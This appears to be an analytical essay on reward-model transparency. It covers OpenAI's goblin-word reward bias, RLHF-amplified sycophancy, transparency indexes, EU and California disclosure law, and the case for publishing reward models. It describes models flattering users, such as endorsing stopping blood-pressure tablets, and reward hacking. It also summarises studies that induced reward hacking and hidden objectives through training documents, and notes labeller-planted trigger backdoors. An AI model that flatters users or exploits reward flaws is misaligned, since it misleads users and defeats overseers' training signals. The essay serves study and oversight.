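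The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. To look for another cause, OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare replies the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the replies with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

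OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop was one cause. The reward favoured playful replies, some of which mentioned goblins. Developers then used the model's replies as examples for later training, and the next model learned to mention goblins more readily. When staff searched the example answers for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

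OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company instructed the model in Codex to avoid using those words.

This is better evidence than OpenAI gave about GPT-4o, because it includes a direct comparison of scores. It is also rare evidence from a commercial system that a policy can learn a reward's bias toward particular words and show it outside the setting in which the developer applied the reward.

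The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the words, however, because a reply that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playful replies. Replacing "goblin" with a dull word in otherwise identical replies would show how much the word itself affected the score. OpenAI didn't reveal how many datasets it examined (76.2% could mean 16 out of 21 or 762 out of 1,000) or how much higher the replies with creatures scored. It also didn't reveal whether the reward came from a model trained on preferences or from a language model applying a written description of the personality. The fault might lie in labellers' choices in the first case, and in the description or the language model's own biases in the second.

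### OpenAI's Model Spec and its rewards

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets.

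OpenAI has described some links between its Model Spec and the rewards it uses in training. When it first published the Spec in 2024, it intended it as a guideline for people who produce RLHF data, so the Spec partly serves the same purpose as the InstructGPT labeling instructions. Later that year, OpenAI researchers described a method called deliberative alignment, in which a language model with access to the company's safety rules grades replies to risky prompts and supplies part of the reward. In its report on GPT-4o, OpenAI also listed consistency with the Spec among the factors it considers when choosing reward signals.

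How the values become scores remains unknown. Suppose a user asks for encouragement about a business plan that is likely to lose their savings. Encouragement might be the more faithful reply, while a warning would be more honest and caring. OpenAI can state in the Spec which reply it wants, but the model learns from the reward, and a reward that includes users' votes may be higher for the other reply. The Spec already discouraged flattery in April 2025, but the updated GPT-4o still flattered people.

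Lambert calls the link from preference data to behaviour "largely unaudited", because outsiders can't compare the instructions labellers received with the resulting model. They can compare a finished model with the Spec, but if the model departs from it, they can't tell whether the labellers misread the rules, the reward model learned the wrong preferences or another signal outweighed the reward model's.

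### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Stanford index is the best-known measure of disclosure by AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The mean score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The mean may have fallen partly because the test became harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed. But companies also became less cooperative. Of those the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

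None of the 100 indicators is named for reward models. Reward models appear in the scoring notes on energy, carbon and water, but only as something whose training might add to the total. The three indicators closest to the layers of disclosure cover the main sources of new human-generated data, the instructions for producing that data, and the objective of each stage of training.

IBM earned all three points, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Mistral earned none. xAI scored zero on all 12 indicators for acquiring data, so it earned neither of the two points for human data. AI21 Labs scored on 11 of those 12 indicators, so it earned at least one of the two. Roughly half of the 13 companies disclosed the stages and objectives of training.

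Even a company with all three points might reveal very little about its reward model. The scoring notes' example of a sufficient description of the RLHF stage is that it "aligns model outputs with human preference judgments", which covers only the first layer. The indicator for instructions is stricter and would cover labellers' guidelines if preference labels are among the company's five largest sources of human-generated data.

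The index also omits some of the developers that publish most about their rewards. NVIDIA and Microsoft declined to take part, and the researchers excluded non-profit organisations such as the Allen Institute. DeepSeek scored only 32 overall, although it described R1's reward models. A company's total score is therefore a poor guide to how much it has published about its rewards.

Other recent assessments don't supply the missing information. Mamirov and his co-authors built a scoring system with fields such as hallucinations, child safety and flattery, but none for reward models or human feedback. xAI scored about 80% in their system, which shows how much a score depends on the choice of fields. The latest edition on the Stanford index's website is still the 2025 one. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses 13 organisations, but it covers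 the effects of models after release rather than their training.

### What the law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 and Google's (2026) for Gemini follow a standard form. It has fields for public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, but none for rewards, labellers' instructions or how each dataset was used in training. For instance, OpenAI states that it may use conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, but the form doesn't require it to say whether users' votes served as a reward.

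The form also measures data by volume, which tends to hide preference data. OpenAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each would total a billion tokens, at most 0.01% of that amount, but they could have a large effect on how the model behaves.

The Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation that covers their training methods, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. Complete documentation would have to describe the reward. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but it is not intended for the public.

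The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as a way to comply with the Act, contains a form for this documentation. The Code does not specifically require companies to publish a reward model or its preference data. It encourages signatories to consider making some of the documentation public, but Wan and colleagues note that the Act gives the Code no power to require this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the full Code by late 2025, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. Penalties under the Act's rules for these models were due to begin in August 2026.

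California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report on its intended uses and their assessments of those risks. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, which the law defines by catastrophic harm, loss of control or theft of a model's weights. The law doesn't mention reward models. The flattery in GPT-4o and the goblins wouldn't have qualified as critical safety incidents, so the law wouldn't require a developer that found a similar fault today to disclose what it had rewarded.

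## The arguments for and against publishing reward models

Lambert and colleagues end their 2023 paper by asking developers to share more about their reward models, through open or partly open releases. The same year, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that nobody can judge whether RLHF makes AI systems safe without some disclosure. Set out in full, the case has four premises:

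1. The reward model shapes how the finished policy behaves.
2. Tests of the finished policy can't fully reveal what the reward model favours.
3. Outsiders would find faults that developers miss.
4. The benefit of finding these faults exceeds the cost of disclosure.

### Testing the premises

Suppose a user says he has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets because he feels fine, and asks whether that was sensible. Some replies praise him for listening to his body, and others tell him to speak to his doctor. A reward model scores the flattering replies 0.3 higher, which corresponds to 57% of labellers preferring them to the others. If the starting policy flatters him 10% of the time and the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty flatters him 69% of the time.

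Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general formula:

change in the share of flattering replies = p(1 − p) × (m_flattering − m_other) / Z

Here p is the starting share, each m is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's replies of that kind, and Z is the same average over all its replies. They also scored replies with public reward models, using questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's first one. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of N replies increased agreement on those prompts as N grew, and reduced it on the others.

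This supports the first premise, although the effect varies. A reward model matters less when most of the reward comes from programs that check outputs, and its benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well a policy trained with it will perform.

The formula also supports the second premise. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting policy almost never flatters the user. With a starting share of 0.1%, the same reward model raises flattery to only 2%, even though it still favours flattery by 0.3. Someone who asked the question 20 times would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no flattery. Lambert and colleagues point out that a developer may reuse a private reward model to train its next policy, which might start out flattering users more often.

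In principle, an outsider could compute the policy's implicit reward, as with DPO, but they would need both the starting and finished policies. Training also usually stops short of the optimum, and the computed reward would combine every reward signal the developer used. The second premise is therefore sound for closed systems.

The evidence for the third premise is less direct. Lambert predicted on Interconnects that academics would find many problems once a lab released a capable reward model, and academics have since found several in open reward models, including value biases inherited from the base model. Those findings don't show that developers miss such faults in their private models. OpenAI traced the goblins in its models' output to a reward using training records that no outsider had, but it did so only after release. A proper test would have outsiders and the developer's own staff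 examine the same reward model separately.

The fourth premise is a judgement about costs, and most of the objections to disclosure concern it.

### Testing the deployed policy instead

Users never interact with the reward model. A biased reward model may still produce a harmless policy if other rewards correct the bias, and a good one may produce a bad policy. An inspector with limited time would therefore do better to test the product, which reflects every stage of training.

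This argument is right about what should decide whether a model is released. In the tablets example with 69% flattery, one well-chosen question to the policy would expose the problem. But testers have to think of that question, and none of OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o measured flattery. With a reward model, they can score thousands of possible replies and read those with the highest and lowest scores, including replies that the current policy rarely writes. Disclosure is therefore most useful when a fault is rare in the policy or when the developer will use the same reward model again. Casper and colleagues ask for separate evaluation reports on the reward model and the policy.

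### Gaming the score

Anyone with a reward model's weights can search for text that scores highly regardless of its quality. If the developer uses the score only in training, an ordinary user gains little from this, because nobody rewards the user's text. The danger is greater if the score has other uses. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace where workers submit replies, a reward model scores them and a settlement service pays the workers based on the scores. Workers who had the reward model could tune their replies to raise their scores.

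Publishing details of the labelling process could also help saboteurs. Casper and colleagues warn that a malicious labeller could choose harmful replies whenever a certain phrase appears, so that the trained model behaves badly in response to that phrase. A labeller who knew the quality checks could evade them more easily.

Keeping a reward model secret offers less protection than it seems to, because reinforcement learning already searches for text the model overrates, on a much larger scale than most people could. One reason to let outsiders examine reward models is that they could find such text before training. A developer could withhold any reward model used to decide payments or filter content, and publish the others when it stops using them. But outsiders would then find faults only after policies had been trained with those models.

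### Teaching later models to exploit the flaws

Language models learn from public text, so a published account of a reward model's weaknesses could end up in the training data of a model that the same reward model will score. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a related effect in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on invented documents that said Claude often exploits flaws in its rewards but contained no demonstrations of this. In the largest model, the rate of such behaviour rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Training instead on documents that said the opposite lowered it to 3.5%.

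Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used the effect deliberately in a 2025 paper, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model partly on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, so that it learned to exploit those flaws, and then had teams of researchers try to find out what was wrong with it.

The objection therefore has some evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from training on a large amount of text. Most of the change that Hu and colleagues measured came within about 59 million tokens, roughly the length of 4,400 reports of 10,000 words each. Realistic later training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with tests, though slight increases in milder kinds of bad behaviour remained.

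In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. Each model then chose between a well-behaved and a badly behaved action in thousands of scenarios.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the added text | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
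| With about 1% added text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With about 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |

Public discussion of AI seems to affect models' behaviour, since removing it from the training data helped. But adding text about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over to other scenarios, and adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Developers can therefore counteract published criticism without suppressing it. None of the added text described a particular reward model, so the risk of publishing an exact description of one is still unmeasured.

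The forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* sensibly recommends withholding descriptions of dangers that are new, hard to think of or especially terrible, and discussing other dangers openly, because secrecy would deprive researchers outside the main labs of information they need. A reward model's preference for lists or flattery doesn't fit any of those descriptions, so by this standard it can be discussed openly. An account of a reward model's flaws is most useful to a policy being trained with that reward model, so a developer can reduce the risk by retiring or correcting the reward model before publishing the details.

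### Contracts, privacy and competition

Some developers could not publish everything even if they wanted to. Their contracts with data vendors may forbid it, and preference pairs taken from real conversations can contain health details or names. Reward models are also expensive to build, and a rival could download a published one and train on its scores without paying for any labels.

These are good reasons for withholding particular items, especially raw data, but weaker ones for withholding an accuracy figure or the number of labellers. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues already generally give a company the point if it clearly states that a contract prevents disclosure. One company that refused to take part told them that this kind of transparency did not suit businesses that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell to other businesses.

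Casper and colleagues accept that publishing some details could spread dangerous capabilities. But they argue that developers can often describe safety measures without explaining how to build the system, and can show the rest to auditors privately.

In a post on Interconnects, Lambert suggests a less respectable motive for staying silent. Once a company documents a problem, the public can hold it responsible for fixing it, and regulation may follow. Companies therefore have a reason not to disclose even when disclosure wouldn't hurt them commercially, so their reluctance is poor evidence of how much commercial harm it would do.

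### Rewards with many parts

A modern developer may have no single reward model to publish, because it trains its policy on several reward signals in proportions that change between training stages. Releasing only one component could mislead outsiders about what the policy learned to do.

The proposal that best answers this comes from *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), which predates ChatGPT. It describes a document that a developer updates for as long as a system is in use. The developer records what the reward includes, how its terms are scaled and which measures are monitored but left out of the reward. The developer also lists known failures, names events that would trigger a review and logs changes with the reasons for them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents these reports as a third kind of documentation, alongside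 those that already exist for models and datasets, for use by regulators as well as designers.

One example covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve through users' feedback. The report includes questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline. For GPT-4o, a report of this kind would have recorded the new signal from users' votes and the weight given to it. But developers write these reports themselves, so any bias they haven't noticed will be missing.

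### Recommendations and their uptake

Casper and colleagues list what developers should tell the public or auditors when they use RLHF for high-stakes systems. On human feedback, the list covers how developers chose and trained labellers, how they selected the examples, what form the feedback took and how consistent the labellers were. On the reward model, it covers the loss function, how developers handled disagreement and the results of evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model fail, but not the model's weights. The remaining items are tests of the policy, audits, expected failures and plans for correcting them.

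The item on selecting examples may matter more than it seems. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model will favour agreement more strongly if the people who write the prompts also judge the replies, because they will prefer replies that share their mistakes. Outsiders can't check for this without knowing who wrote the prompts and who judged the replies. Figures on consistency can also miss a bias that all the labellers share. Working conditions common to them all, such as long shifts, can cause such a bias, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that checks on agreement won't remove it.

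AI companies have been slow to adopt Reward Reports. In the 2025 transparency index, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and methods behind their models. OpenAI's accounts of the flattery and goblin incidents contain some of what a Reward Report would, but it wrote them after the harm had occurred.

Confidential audits would give a few outsiders much deeper access. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reviewed what three developers had published about monitoring their models' reasoning. It recommends repeating the review with evaluators who work inside the companies or with an independent verification organisation. This would also suit reward models, since auditors could read the preference data without breaching contracts or privacy. However, the public would have to trust the auditors,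 and a developer might release only the flattering results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers to say which evaluations they left unreported. It also suggests cryptographic commitments, which let a developer prove later that it has not changed a result.

A developer could also keep the weights private but let outsiders submit replies and receive scores. Liao and colleagues built a system that attaches a proof to each score, showing that the score came from a particular registered reward model. For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, producing a score and its proof took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking the proof took 2 to 5 seconds. The version of the model that allows such proofs agreed with the original on 93.5 to 99% of pairs. The proof doesn't show that the scores are unbiased, or that the developer used this reward model to train its policy. Outsiders could also train an imitation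 of the reward model if they collected enough scores, so a developer would probably limit the number of queries.

### Which proposals would have caught the flattery

The reward model that slightly favours flattering medical advice shows how much these proposals differ in practice.

| Disclosure | Would it expose the flattery before release? |
|---|---|
| Reward Report | Only if the developer had tested for flattery, though readers could notice that the test was missing |
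| Labeller instructions | Only if they asked for supportive replies, and not if the preference came from the labellers or the base model |
| Overall accuracy | No, because failing every such question costs one point if they make up 1% of the test |
| Accuracy on pairs of flattering and corrective medical replies | Yes |
| Query access to scores | Yes, if it opens early enough and someone asks about medicine |
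| Confidential audit | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Weights published with the finished product | No, but outsiders could find the fault before the next policy trains on it |

Shapira and colleagues' method would work with either query access or an audit. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the average scores. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.18 on one prompt, too large to establish a gap of 0.3. Over 50 similar prompts, the standard error falls to 0.025, which is small enough to detect that gap clearly. An auditor with the weights could compute the 6,400 scores this requires quickly. Producing them all with proofs, at 50 seconds each, would take a single machine over three days, so an outsider would do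 better to request proofs for a random sample.

The developer could run the same test without disclosing anything. A confidential audit has the advantage that someone else chooses what to test. Auditors with the preference data could also find out whether the flattery came from the labels. For this fault, an audit before release would do more good than publishing the weights afterwards.
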